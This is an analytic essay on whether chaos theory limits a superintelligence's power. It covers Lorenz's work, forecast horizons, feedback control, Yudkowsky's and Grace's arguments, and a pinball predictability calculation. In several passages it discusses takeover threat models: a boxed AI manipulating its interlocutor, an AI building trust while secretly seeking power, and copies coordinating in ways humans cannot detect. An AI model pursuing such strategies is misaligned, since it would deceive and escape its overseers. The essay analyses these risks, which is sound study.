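# Could a superintelligence gain power in practice, or does chaos limit what any agent can control?

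## What the dispute is about, and what chaos means

In writing about AI risk, a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks but still obeys physical law. The main worry is takeover, in which such a system gains power over humanity that humans cannot reverse. How likely that is depends partly on how much intelligence can do by itself. Some people think a mind far beyond ours could reshape the world to suit almost any goal. Others answer that much of the world is chaotic, meaning that tiny causes grow into large effects nobody can predict. They argue that an agent that controls only a small part of such a world can steer it only a little, however intelligent it is.

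A story that circulates among people who discuss these risks illustrates the disagreement. Developers keep an AI in a box, meaning that its only link to the world is a conversation with a person. The AI makes one odd remark, which leads the person to speak in a slightly different tone to whoever she meets next. This sets off a chain of events that no human could make sense of, ending in microscopic factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, retells the story in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) in order to reject it. The group admits that it has never found the story in writing, so it may be a caricature rather than a view anyone has defended. Still, it raises the good question of whether any mind could plan such a chain of events.

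AI Impacts thinks the plan would not work, because it needs a correct forecast at every step and at least one step depends on a process that no intelligence could predict. This is a convincing objection to this particular plan, but it doesn't apply to other plans. AI Impacts itself notes that many people's views don't depend on this story.

### Three claims that get run together

Much of the argument goes wrong because people confuse three claims. The first is that no agent is omnipotent. The second is that chaos limits how far ahead an agent can choose outcomes, and that this limit can be calculated from how well the agent can measure and how hard it can push. The third, the one that matters for safety, is that this limit would stop an AI from overpowering humanity.

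Hardly anyone disputes that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, but this settles very little. Establishing a specific limit on what it could predict or control requires mathematics for a particular system, with particular numbers. Showing that the limit would keep us safe also requires an account of what a takeover would involve and a comparison with humans, who face the same chaos. For example, a proof that no mind can forecast rain a year ahead offers little reassurance if seizing power doesn't require such a forecast.

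*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) drew this complaint from a reader. The essay's title denies omniscience, but it opens by discussing headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the skill ceiling, the best performance any intelligence could reach. The reader imagined an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. Such a system would be far more capable than us without being omniscient. The complaint seems fair, although the essay grants that many tasks have ample headroom left. The essay also defines superintelligence more strongly than is usual, as arbitrarily high cognitive ability within the laws of physics. This definition helps its case, because any limit on such a capable mind also applies to less capable ones.

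### From Laplace to Lorenz

The idea of a mind that could foresee everything is much older than computers. In the best-known version, from 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could analyze them all. It would be certain of everything, past and future. Laplace thought that astronomy offered a feeble idea of such a mind, and that humans would always remain infinitely far from it.

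In modern terms, Laplace's intelligence knows the exact state of the world. A system's state is the full list of quantities that fix what it is doing at one moment. In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (1993) gives the example of a model pendulum, which needs two numbers, the position and speed of the bob. A fairly realistic model of a breaking wave would need dozens or, more likely, hundreds. Prediction means working out a later state from what one knows of the present state. If fixed laws govern the system, its exact present state determines its exact future. Real observers know the present state only approximately, and they had always hoped that a small error at the start would stay small.

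Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, discovered by accident that a tiny difference in a model's starting numbers can produce entirely different weather. He was simulating a toy atmosphere of about a dozen variables on an early computer. To examine one stretch more closely, he restarted the simulation with numbers from an earlier printout. An hour later, the model had simulated two months, and the new weather was nothing like the old. He suspected a bad vacuum tube, but the new figures had matched the old ones at first, then begun to differ in the last decimal place, with the difference doubling about every four simulated days. The printout had rounded the numbers to three decimals. *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025) gives the example of .506127, which was re-entered as .506. Most accounts date this to 1961, but Lorenz recalls describing it at a meeting in Tokyo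 in 1960, so it probably happened a little earlier.

What certainly belongs to 1961 is a visit to a colleague, Barry Saltzman, who had a set of seven equations for a fluid heated from below and one solution that refused to settle down. Four of the seven variables soon shrank to almost nothing, and Lorenz kept the other three. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, published the result:

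dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X stands for the strength and direction of the fluid's overturning, Y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z for how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The equations contain no randomness, yet the sequence of motions they produce never repeats. The simulated fluid turns one way in widening swings until the motion reverses, then turns the other way for a varying number of swings. Lorenz was partly lucky to find this, because he used the constant 10, which suits water, and he later noted that the value for air, about 1, would have given perfectly regular motion. The same equations can be chaotic or not depending on one number, which is a reason to ask for evidence of chaos in each case.

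The paper's more general result is that, under mild conditions, a system that stays within bounds and never settles into repetition must be unstable, so two states "differing by imperceptible amounts" may in time become quite different. The paper does not use the word chaos, as *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, in Science News, points out. Chaos now means the behaviour of a bounded system in which tiny differences in the state grow exponentially. Exponential growth without bounds is not enough, since the balances of two bank accounts earning compound interest also drift apart exponentially and are easy to predict.

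The phenomenon's popular name, the butterfly effect, comes from Lorenz's 1972 question of whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. Specialists still disagree about the answer. Campbell quotes the atmospheric scientist Roger Pielke Sr., who says categorically that it does not, and the mathematician Bo-Wen Shen, who calls the idea a metaphor. The answer hardly matters for the boxed AI. Even if a flap could set off a tornado, an agent trying to cause one this way would have to know which flap to make, and chaos prevents the forecast it would need.

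### How fast errors grow

Suppose an observer's picture of the state is off by a small amount d0. In a chaotic system the error after a time t is, on average,

d(t) = d0 exp(Lt)

where L is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small difference grows. A system with many variables has several such exponents, because a small ball of possible states stretches in some directions and shrinks in others. The largest one soon dominates, and that is the L in the formula. The time an error takes to double is ln(2)/L.

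Now let D be the largest error the observer can tolerate. Setting d(T) equal to D and taking logarithms gives the time for which the forecast remains usable:

T = (1/L) ln(D/d0)

If D is the error from always forecasting the long-run average, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than that average.

We can roughly check this against Lorenz's accident. The difference between his two runs doubled every four days, so L is about 0.173 per day. He rounded .506127 to .506, so d0 is 0.000127. If we count the resemblance as lost once the difference reaches 0.5, about the size of the number itself, then T is 48 days, which is consistent with Lorenz seeing the resemblance vanish somewhere in the second month.

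For any forecaster, human or not, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the initial precision. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds the same amount, ln(10)/L, to the horizon rather than making it ten times longer. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reports that large models of the atmosphere generally produced error-doubling times of two to four days, which would give the following horizons.

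| Initial error as a share of the tolerable error | Doubling in 2 days | Doubling in 3 days | Doubling in 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.6 days | 10.0 days | 13.3 days |
| 1/100 | 13.3 days | 19.9 days | 26.6 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days | 29.9 days | 39.9 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 39.9 days | 59.8 days | 79.7 days |

If errors double every three days, instruments a hundred thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about fifty days. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. The limit for the real atmosphere may be stricter, since Lorenz argued in 1969 that its forecast horizon stays fixed however good the instruments become.

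The 1963 paper contains an even simpler example of the same loss. Lorenz noticed that each peak of Z almost exactly determines the next one, and he replaced this relation with an idealised rule for a number M between 0 and 1. If M is below one half, the next value is 2M; if it is above, the next value is 2 − 2M. Either way, any error in M doubles with each peak, so predicting each further peak requires one more binary digit of the starting value. A system's entropy rate is the amount of new uncertainty that its own dynamics create per unit of time. Here it is one bit per peak.

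Heninger and Johnson list obstacles that would keep a superintelligence from escaping chaos by measuring perfectly. Instruments have finite precision, calculations carry numerical error, outside forces disturb the system, and there is thermal and quantum noise at the smallest scales. Better engineering can reduce some of these, but not all. In a strongly chaotic system, the remaining uncertainty soon matters. On an idealised pinball table, uncertainty the size of an atom spoils the forecast after about 12 bounces.

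The growth law holds only while the error is small. Later the growth slows, and the error levels off at about the size one would get by picking a realistic state at random. Some things about the system remain predictable even then. A chaotic system keeps returning to the same range of states, and in many cases it visits each part of that range with about the same frequency no matter where it started. In those cases, a small error at the start changes the order of events but not their long-run frequencies.

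Lorenz defines weather as the state of the atmosphere at one instant and climate as the statistics of many such states. He also distinguishes asking whether the next century will be colder than this one from asking how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would change the climate. A planner's questions are usually of the second kind, because they concern the effects of an action, and answering them doesn't require knowing the weather on a given day. But the statistics are not always reliable, because some systems behave one way for a long time and then switch to another. Lorenz thought ice ages might be a switch of this sort.

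### Prediction is one thing and control another

Around 1950, well before Lorenz's accident, the mathematician John von Neumann saw instability as an opportunity for control. The remark usually attributed to him, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control," seems to be the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of his idea. *Unstable Quotes*, from Today in Science History, traces it to Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*, where Dyson was recalling a talk at Princeton. MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, lists the line among von Neumann's own sayings, and Scientific Russia gives a slightly reordered version. When von Neumann applied for funds to run the 1950 forecasts on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, he named weather modification as a possible outcome, according to *Can We Control the Weather?* (ThatsMaths, 2022).

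As Dyson remembered the scheme, aircraft carrying smoke generators would warm or cool the air where it was least stable, so that a small push would be enough to control the weather. Dyson thought that chaos made the plan unworkable, because a small push moves a chaotic system into another motion that is just as unpredictable. That is a sound objection to open-loop control, in which an agent acts on a plan fixed beforehand, such as a single push, without observing the system again. With feedback control, by contrast, the agent observes the system repeatedly and corrects it each time.

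The difference is large. If errors double every three days, an agent that looks once a day faces an error that has grown by about a quarter since its last look, while an agent that fixes its plan for a month faces an error about a thousand times its original size. The agent with feedback needs enough control authority (the largest push it can give in one step) to cancel the growth since its last look together with any disturbance, meaning a change it neither caused nor saw coming.

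Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, built such a loop around Lorenz's three equations of 1963. Their controller has only noisy measurements, taken at regular intervals, and runs three slightly different forecasts from them. If any forecast shows the fluid reversing direction, the controller adds small nudges until the next measurement, then repeats the process. With suitable settings, this kept the simulated fluid turning one way. So the sensitivity that ruins a long forecast can also make small pushes effective, much as von Neumann hoped, provided the controller keeps measuring the fluid.

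Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay made much the same point. One argued that an agent with even a tiny influence on a chaotic system could largely control it as far ahead as it liked, if its measurements and models were precise enough. Another agreed, but only if the agent keeps intervening, because a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wanted once they lose contact. The AI in the story makes one remark and can't check its effect afterwards, which is about the worst position a controller could be in. An AI that talks to people every day and sees how they respond has a much better chance of control.

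## Arguments about whether intelligence brings power

An AI that talks to people every day has many chances to influence them. People were arguing about whether a far more intelligent mind could use such chances to gain power well before AI Impacts brought chaos theory into the debate. The best-known argument that it could comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

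### Intelligence as steering

Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as a capacity to steer the future. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on steering. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by how much the agent prefers them. Let p be the share that are at least as good, by the agent's lights, as the one it got. Its optimization power, in bits, is

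log2(1/p)

An agent that gets a one-in-a-million outcome has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power, and one that gets a one-in-a-trillion outcome has exerted about 40. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, steered the game into the small set of positions in which it won, while Kasparov tried to steer the game elsewhere.

Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this to a friend driving you to the airport in a strange city, when you know where you will end up but not which turns you will take. Feedback control also makes it possible to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, so being unable to foresee a chain of events doesn't show that an agent can't reach its goal.

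Intelligence brings power only where the agent's actions can affect the outcome. A commenter on the 2008 essay pointed out that no amount of intelligence helps at fair roulette, but that it helps a little at blackjack and a great deal at chess and Go. Much of the dispute about chaos is over how much of the world resembles roulette.

Another commenter asked what separates optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not just bits of optimization power in a single domain. An intelligent agent must therefore achieve unlikely goals in many domains without using much computation. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

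The argument from this definition to power goes roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes, efficiently and in many domains.
2. A superintelligence would have far more of this ability than any human or human organisation.
3. From the position in which the AI starts, this ability is enough to gain power over humans.
4. So a superintelligence that wanted power over humans could gain it.

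The weak point is the claim about the AI's starting position, which no definition can establish. Yudkowsky himself writes that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality." His example is a critic who defined self-improvement as an increase in an isolated program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it. This quantity provably grows only with the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky answers that the proof limits a real AI only if having a large impact requires that kind of growth, and he thinks it plainly does not. One could make the same reply to the logarithmic limit on forecasting a chaotic system.

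Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue over four chapters that superintelligent machines would pursue their own ends, that these ends would not be what any human intended, that the machines would achieve them better by taking resources people need to survive, and that they would be able to build their own infrastructure and quickly make the world uninhabitable. They conclude that if all four claims hold, humanity will die.

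Only the last of these is about what intelligence can do. The others are about what an AI would want, so someone could accept them all and still doubt that the AI would succeed. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason for those limits to lie close to human ability.

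### The comparison with chimpanzees

They expect that an AI could be far more capable than humans mainly because humans are far more capable than chimpanzees. Over thirty years, they note, humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees none. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, an early essay by Yudkowsky, makes the same point about our ancestors, who had no claws, armour or venom, but whose descendants walked on the moon. The essay also disputes the claim that success depends on things other than intelligence, such as charisma, guns and money, because charisma comes from the brain and humans invented guns and money.

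Written out, the comparison becomes this argument.

1. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, and chimpanzees don't control what happens to humans.
2. Humans have this control because of what human brains can do.
3. A superintelligence would surpass humans in the same abilities by a wide margin.
4. So a superintelligence would control what happens to humans.

One problem is that the argument generalises from a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, finds the analogy compelling but asks for other pairs of species in which the more intelligent one dominates. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a counterexample. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats, yet they don't rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over their environment. Grace is right that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. But neither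 elephants nor gnats accumulate inventions over generations, so the example may have little bearing on a contest between two kinds of mind that both can.

Timing is a more serious problem. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* dates the first people who looked like us to about 200,000 years ago, and the burst of creativity in which they began to act like us to about 50,000 years ago. For most of that history, people had little more power over the world than chimpanzees. Their greatest gains came later still, with farming and then industry, and the industrial revolution was far too quick for evolution to have improved people's brains. Instead, the stock of knowledge that people passed on grew. *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by Joseph Henrich, is the usual reference for this view, and *Limits to Learning*, another forum post, criticizes AI researchers for neglecting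 it.

Grace illustrates the point with Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks sent from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than from his own. On this view, MIRI's point about guns and money is true but proves less than it seems to, since no single brain invented either from nothing.

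Still, brains must matter, because chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little. The Scientific American article suggests that the creative burst depended on a specialisation of the brain, such as the one for language, which would give biology a larger role. So culture explains why humans took so long to gain power, but it doesn't show that a more capable mind would gain nothing.

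An AI would not have to wait for knowledge to accumulate as humans did, because it can start from what people have already written down. Grace expects AI systems to be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating, so her account of human success may make them stronger competitors than a simple comparison of brains would. But she cautions that some knowledge isn't in any text. People learn habits by living among others, and a factory owner benefits from ideas built into the machines that the owner could not explain. Clearer Thinking (2023) includes culture in the chimpanzee comparison from the start, crediting human dominance to "intelligence, learning, and coordination" together. This seems to be the best version of the comparison, though it raises the standard an AI would have to meet.

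In a newspaper column, *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, Flam (2025) suggests that we expect a smarter AI to dominate us because we are hierarchical primates who instinctively connect rank with dominance. This may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it isn't evidence that the idea is wrong.

### Stalin, authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concludes that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that something must be wrong with the definition, since nobody has Stalin in mind when they talk about superintelligence.

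Patel thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to collaborate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government that gives him authority as legitimate. Physicists do not run the world, despite their intelligence. Patel accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers are making AI smarter by training it on specific valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at these has much to do with power.

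Patel's Stalin example refutes the definition he had offered, and it also counts against measuring intelligence in raw bits. A dictator who wants one policy out of 1,024 equally likely ones, and orders it, has exerted 10 bits of optimization power with hardly any thought. The example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's full definition, which requires efficiency, because Stalin had the resources of a whole state. But requiring efficiency weakens the argument for takeover. If intelligence is what an agent achieves for the resources it uses, a brilliant agent with almost no resources may achieve almost nothing. Whether it could acquire more resources is an empirical question that the definition doesn't settle.

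The observation about physicists is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. People five standard deviations above the mean in power would then average only 1.5 above it in intelligence, an IQ of about 122. The most powerful people would rarely be geniuses, even though extra intelligence helped at every level. But intelligence would account for only 9% of the variation in power, so most of the variation would come from other factors.

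Grace's figures for real people also suggest that intelligence has a modest effect on power. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are only somewhat more intelligent than the public. One could object that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace doubts this, because the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which is comparable to some estimates of the gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random. The objection still has some force, because her figures show what 30 IQ points are worth to a person with one body and 24 hours in a day, and an AI would have neither limit.

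An AI would have handicaps of its own, however. It might not be able to own property, vote or draw a salary, in which case its owners would receive the proceeds of its work. Grace also argues that people cannot check an AI's values, which gives them a reason to prefer a human for a sensitive job even when the AI would do it equally well. But these barriers depend on human decisions, and people can change their minds. An AI could earn trust through years of good work, and would have a strong reason to do so if it secretly wanted power. It could also pay people, or act for someone who already has authority and gradually take over more of that person's decisions. Grace herself describes a future in which AI systems have no rights but are so persuasive that people are in constant danger of willingly handing them power.

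If power depends on getting people to cooperate, social skill is one of the most important abilities for gaining it. Patel and Yudkowsky agree that a machine could have social skill, but they disagree about whether it would develop along with skill at science and engineering or developers would have to train for it separately.

### Dropping the word "intelligence"

We can test how much of the dispute is about the word "intelligence" by asking the question without it. Suppose a system is far better than the best humans at science, engineering, planning and persuasion, and can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow. Could it, or its copies together, gain power over us?

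Patel expects a worrying outcome, but through automated firms outcompeting everyone else "in normal capitalist ways" rather than a single AI outthinking everyone. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares define an intelligence as anything that does the work of predicting and steering, and they have no problem with people who define the term differently in other contexts. Whether Stalin was intelligent therefore depends on the definition, and neither side's forecast depends on the answer.

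Some disagreements remain even after the change of vocabulary, because they are about the world. Patel has in mind a whole economy of machines, while Grace doubts that a small number of somewhat superhuman systems could quickly take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even small intellectual advantages can compound extremely quickly. Whether these claims are right depends on how much thinking the machines do in total, for whom they do it, and how much better than humans anyone can be at the tasks that decide who has power.

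### One genius or a whole society

Grace's best example of the limits of individual genius is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years even though John von Neumann worked on it. She argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology society already has, rather than technology that is twice as good. She allows that in some fields the hardest achievement depends on the single best mind, so an AI slightly better than the best human would at once surpass all of humanity. Mathematics now looks like such a field, since AI has solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve.

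Patel makes a similar point about nations. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. Clever people benefit one another, cooperate more and save more.

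This evidence can also support the other side. If intelligence is useful mainly in groups, the power of AIs would depend on how large and well coordinated a group they could form. One reader, replying to Patel, imagines thousands of copies of a very capable model, differing only in their immediate circumstances, that pursue shared goals in ways humans would struggle to prevent or even detect. The copies could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, and they would have less to argue about than the people a human leader has to bring together, whose talents and aims differ. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2013, when he chose the word "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. Sceptics who argue only against a lone genius therefore miss this possibility, although popular stories about AI risk have encouraged that focus.

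Speed would add to the effect of numbers. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, also from the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, fitting 27 years of thought into one day. This is an estimate of what physics allows, not a forecast for any particular system.

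The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people three years, or 300,000 person-years. Thirty machines, each as able as one worker and 10,000 times as fast, could do that much thinking in a single year. But most of the people on the project were building and running plants, and cleverer supervision would not have made the uranium separate any faster. Copies and speed could therefore get the thinking in a project done quickly, but the rest would still take physical labor, materials and time. To gain power this way, an AI would need people or robots to work for it.

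It is also unclear how much each extra copy would add. Yudkowsky describes several possibilities, which differ in how much an increase in intelligence helps produce further increases. In the most pessimistic one for AI, the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. In another, AI is one more contributor to an economy of billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually enough for humans to react. In the last, an AI uses its gains to improve its own software and hardware and soon far surpasses everyone else. Yudkowsky favours the last, but his evidence, which is mostly about evolution, computing and past growth, is inconclusive.

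Grace frames the issue in terms of how much thinking AI systems do in total. If all the AI systems in the world together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. Only the thinking that the systems direct at gaining power for themselves counts towards a takeover, and at first this might be a tiny part of the total. She thinks a long period with few advanced AIs would give humanity time to learn how to deal with attempts to grab power.

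Grace also asks why the argument doesn't prove that corporations will destroy us. A large company has its own goals, seeks power, and does things far beyond any individual, yet we mostly keep companies under control. One good answer is that companies consist of humans, who can object, resign or inform the police. Another is that companies may be too slow or too divided to compare with a superintelligence. Grace accepts that such differences could matter, but points out that the argument for takeover then has to include them, rather than rest on superhuman ability alone. The protection that human employees provide seems to me the more important difference, and a society of AI copies would lack it.

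### How far above human ability there is room to go

Copies of an AI can't exceed a task's skill ceiling, however many there are. Grace gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a task with no headroom, since a perfect player can do no better than a good human one. She says forks have very little, because they are already about 95% as good as they could be. She also sees little headroom in chaotic systems such as the weather, which are so complex that better performance soon becomes intractable. She expects a lot of headroom in tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck. She guesses that there is plenty overall, but considers the question open.

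Contests differ from other tasks because success depends on being better than the opponent. Yudkowsky mentions that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only a linear increase in the depth of its search, and apparently in its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Chaos imposes the same kind of logarithmic returns on forecasting. But a fixed gap in ratings gives the stronger player the same chance of winning at any level. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points, a figure I have chosen for simplicity. A program with ten more doublings than its opponent, or about a thousand times the computing power, would be rated 500 points higher and would score about 95% under the usual Elo formula.

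*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, makes a related argument against critics who infer from diminishing returns to computing that AI will be weak. It argues that they overlook, among other things, that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate reward. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as people who turned relatively small advantages into dominance. The example is mixed, because smallpox and large armies of local allies contributed much to the conquest of Mexico. Grace also warns that opponents adapt. People get better at resisting advertisements as the advertisements improve, and a superhuman prosecutor would face a superhuman defence lawyer. An advantage lasts only if the other side can't acquire it, and people with good AI tools might be able to keep up.

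The limits that chaos places on forecasting protect people less in a contest, where even a slightly better forecast can give a superintelligence an advantage. A general who can forecast the weather nine days ahead has an edge over one who can forecast it seven days ahead, even if no general will ever forecast it a month ahead.

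## The pinball proof and what it says about skill

If a chaotic system is simple enough, we can calculate how far ahead any forecaster could predict it, however intelligent. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) does this for a ball bouncing between three disks. The essay is part of the AI Impacts investigation of chaos, which Heninger carried out with Aysja Johnson, and is their clearest attempt to derive a limit on skill from mathematics.

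### Twelve bounces

Heninger's simplified table is flat and has no friction, so the ball moves in straight lines at constant speed. Three disks of equal size stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle. When the ball hits a disk, it loses no energy and leaves at the same angle it arrived at. The player launches the ball once and wants it to stay between the disks for as many bounces as possible.

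Let R be the radius of a disk and g the gap between two disks. If the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre, it strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where

b = R sin θ

Now take two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance e apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. The difference is

dθ = e/(R cos θ)

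Reflection doubles this difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two. The two paths therefore leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other, and by the time they have crossed the gap they are at least 2g dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

new error ≥ (2g/R) × old error

Heninger takes R to be 2 cm and g to be 5 cm, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. Twelve bounces multiply an error the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, by about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the middle of a disk, the other misses it.

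Twelve bounces is a generous estimate, because Heninger assumes that the player knows the ball's speed and direction exactly. His inequality also omits some smaller terms that add to the error. If we keep those terms for a ball bouncing head-on between two disks, the error grows by a factor of about 6.9 per bounce instead of 5, and the forecast fails after about ten bounces.

Thinking harder doesn't help, because the player is missing information about where the ball started. The result therefore holds for any intelligence, even one with a perfect simulation of the table. But it covers only open-loop control, where the player launches the ball and then leaves it alone.

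The table below shows how many bounces a player can forecast for each starting error, assuming a factor of 5. The last row uses the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, below which physicists generally think no measurement is possible.

| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| One atom | 11.9 |
| Planck length | 47 |

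Heninger suggests that a superintelligence might predict the ball better than we can after 8 bounces, if it could design better cameras or machine the parts more precisely. By his formula, forecasting 8 bounces requires knowing the starting position to about 50 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can forecast about three. So even on this table, a superintelligence with atomic precision could forecast nearly four times as many bounces as that player, though it could never forecast a hundred.

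### Is one atom really the limit?

Heninger says that nobody could set the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, even in principle. He appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But he doesn't calculate this effect for a pinball, and it is tiny for heavy objects. Fixing the position of an 80-gram ball, about the weight of a real one, to within the width of an atom need only make its velocity uncertain by about 7 × 10^-24 metres per second. At that speed the ball would take nearly half a million years to drift the width of an atom.

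If the ball crosses each gap in a twentieth of a second, the best compromise between precision in position and precision in velocity leaves an error of around 6 × 10^-18 metres, which makes about 22 bounces predictable. Measuring below the scale of an atom is possible. The LIGO observatories, which detect gravitational waves, register changes in the distance between heavy mirrors that are far smaller than an atomic nucleus. So the uncertainty principle does limit how many bounces can be predicted, but it doesn't give Heninger's figure of 12.

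An appendix to the essay describes a fully quantum calculation, in which the ball is a small packet of waves. The packet's centre follows the classical path, while its width grows at the classical chaotic rate. Once the packet has spread across the table, the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. This seems right, but for a heavy ball the spreading can start from a much narrower packet than Heninger assumes.

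In practice, heat would probably spoil the forecast first. The atoms at the surfaces of the ball and the disks are constantly moving, and air molecules keep striking the ball. To go on predicting, a player would have to track all of these too. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues briefly that no superintelligence could do so, based on a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. He imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, guarding a gate between two containers of gas. By watching the molecules and letting only the fast ones through in one direction, the demon could heat one container and cool the other without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence bound by the second law cannot measure and predict the motion of individual atoms.

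That conclusion is too strong. The usual solution to Maxwell's puzzle, which owes most to the physicists Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, allows the demon to measure the molecules. The trouble is that its memory fills up, and erasing each bit releases heat of at least

kT ln(2)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The heat makes up for the order the demon has created, so the second law survives. In other words, the law sets an energy price for each bit of information about atoms, and anyone who can pay the price may have the information. AI Impacts even uses Landauer's principle elsewhere, to estimate how much computation the brain's energy supply could support.

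Tracking molecules can still take a lot of energy. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Recording 100 bits about each of them once would take at least 7,000 joules, which an electric kettle uses in about three seconds. But each molecule collides about 7 billion times a second, and every collision makes the old record less useful. If keeping up with each collision takes ten new bits per molecule, tracking the litre of air would need about 5 trillion watts, more than the world's average electricity consumption. This rough estimate ignores quantum effects, but it suggests that the energy required would stop a superintelligence from tracking the air around a pinball table long before the second law did.

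None of this makes long forecasts possible. Even a player who could measure down to the Planck length couldn't predict where the ball would be after 47 bounces.

### From a short forecast to a low ceiling

The essay uses pinball to make a point about ability in general. AI Impacts compares it with tic-tac-toe, which leaves no room to improve on the best human play, and chess, which left a lot, as computers showed when they passed the best human players long ago. In pinball, AI Impacts says, nobody can plan the next move if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. So humans may be close to the best possible performance at some tasks because the tasks are too hard for anyone.

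The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Skill at many tasks depends on predicting what each available choice would lead to.
2. In a chaotic system, no intelligence can predict this beyond a short horizon.
3. So tasks that involve chaotic systems have a low skill ceiling.
4. So a superintelligence could not be much better than humans at those tasks.

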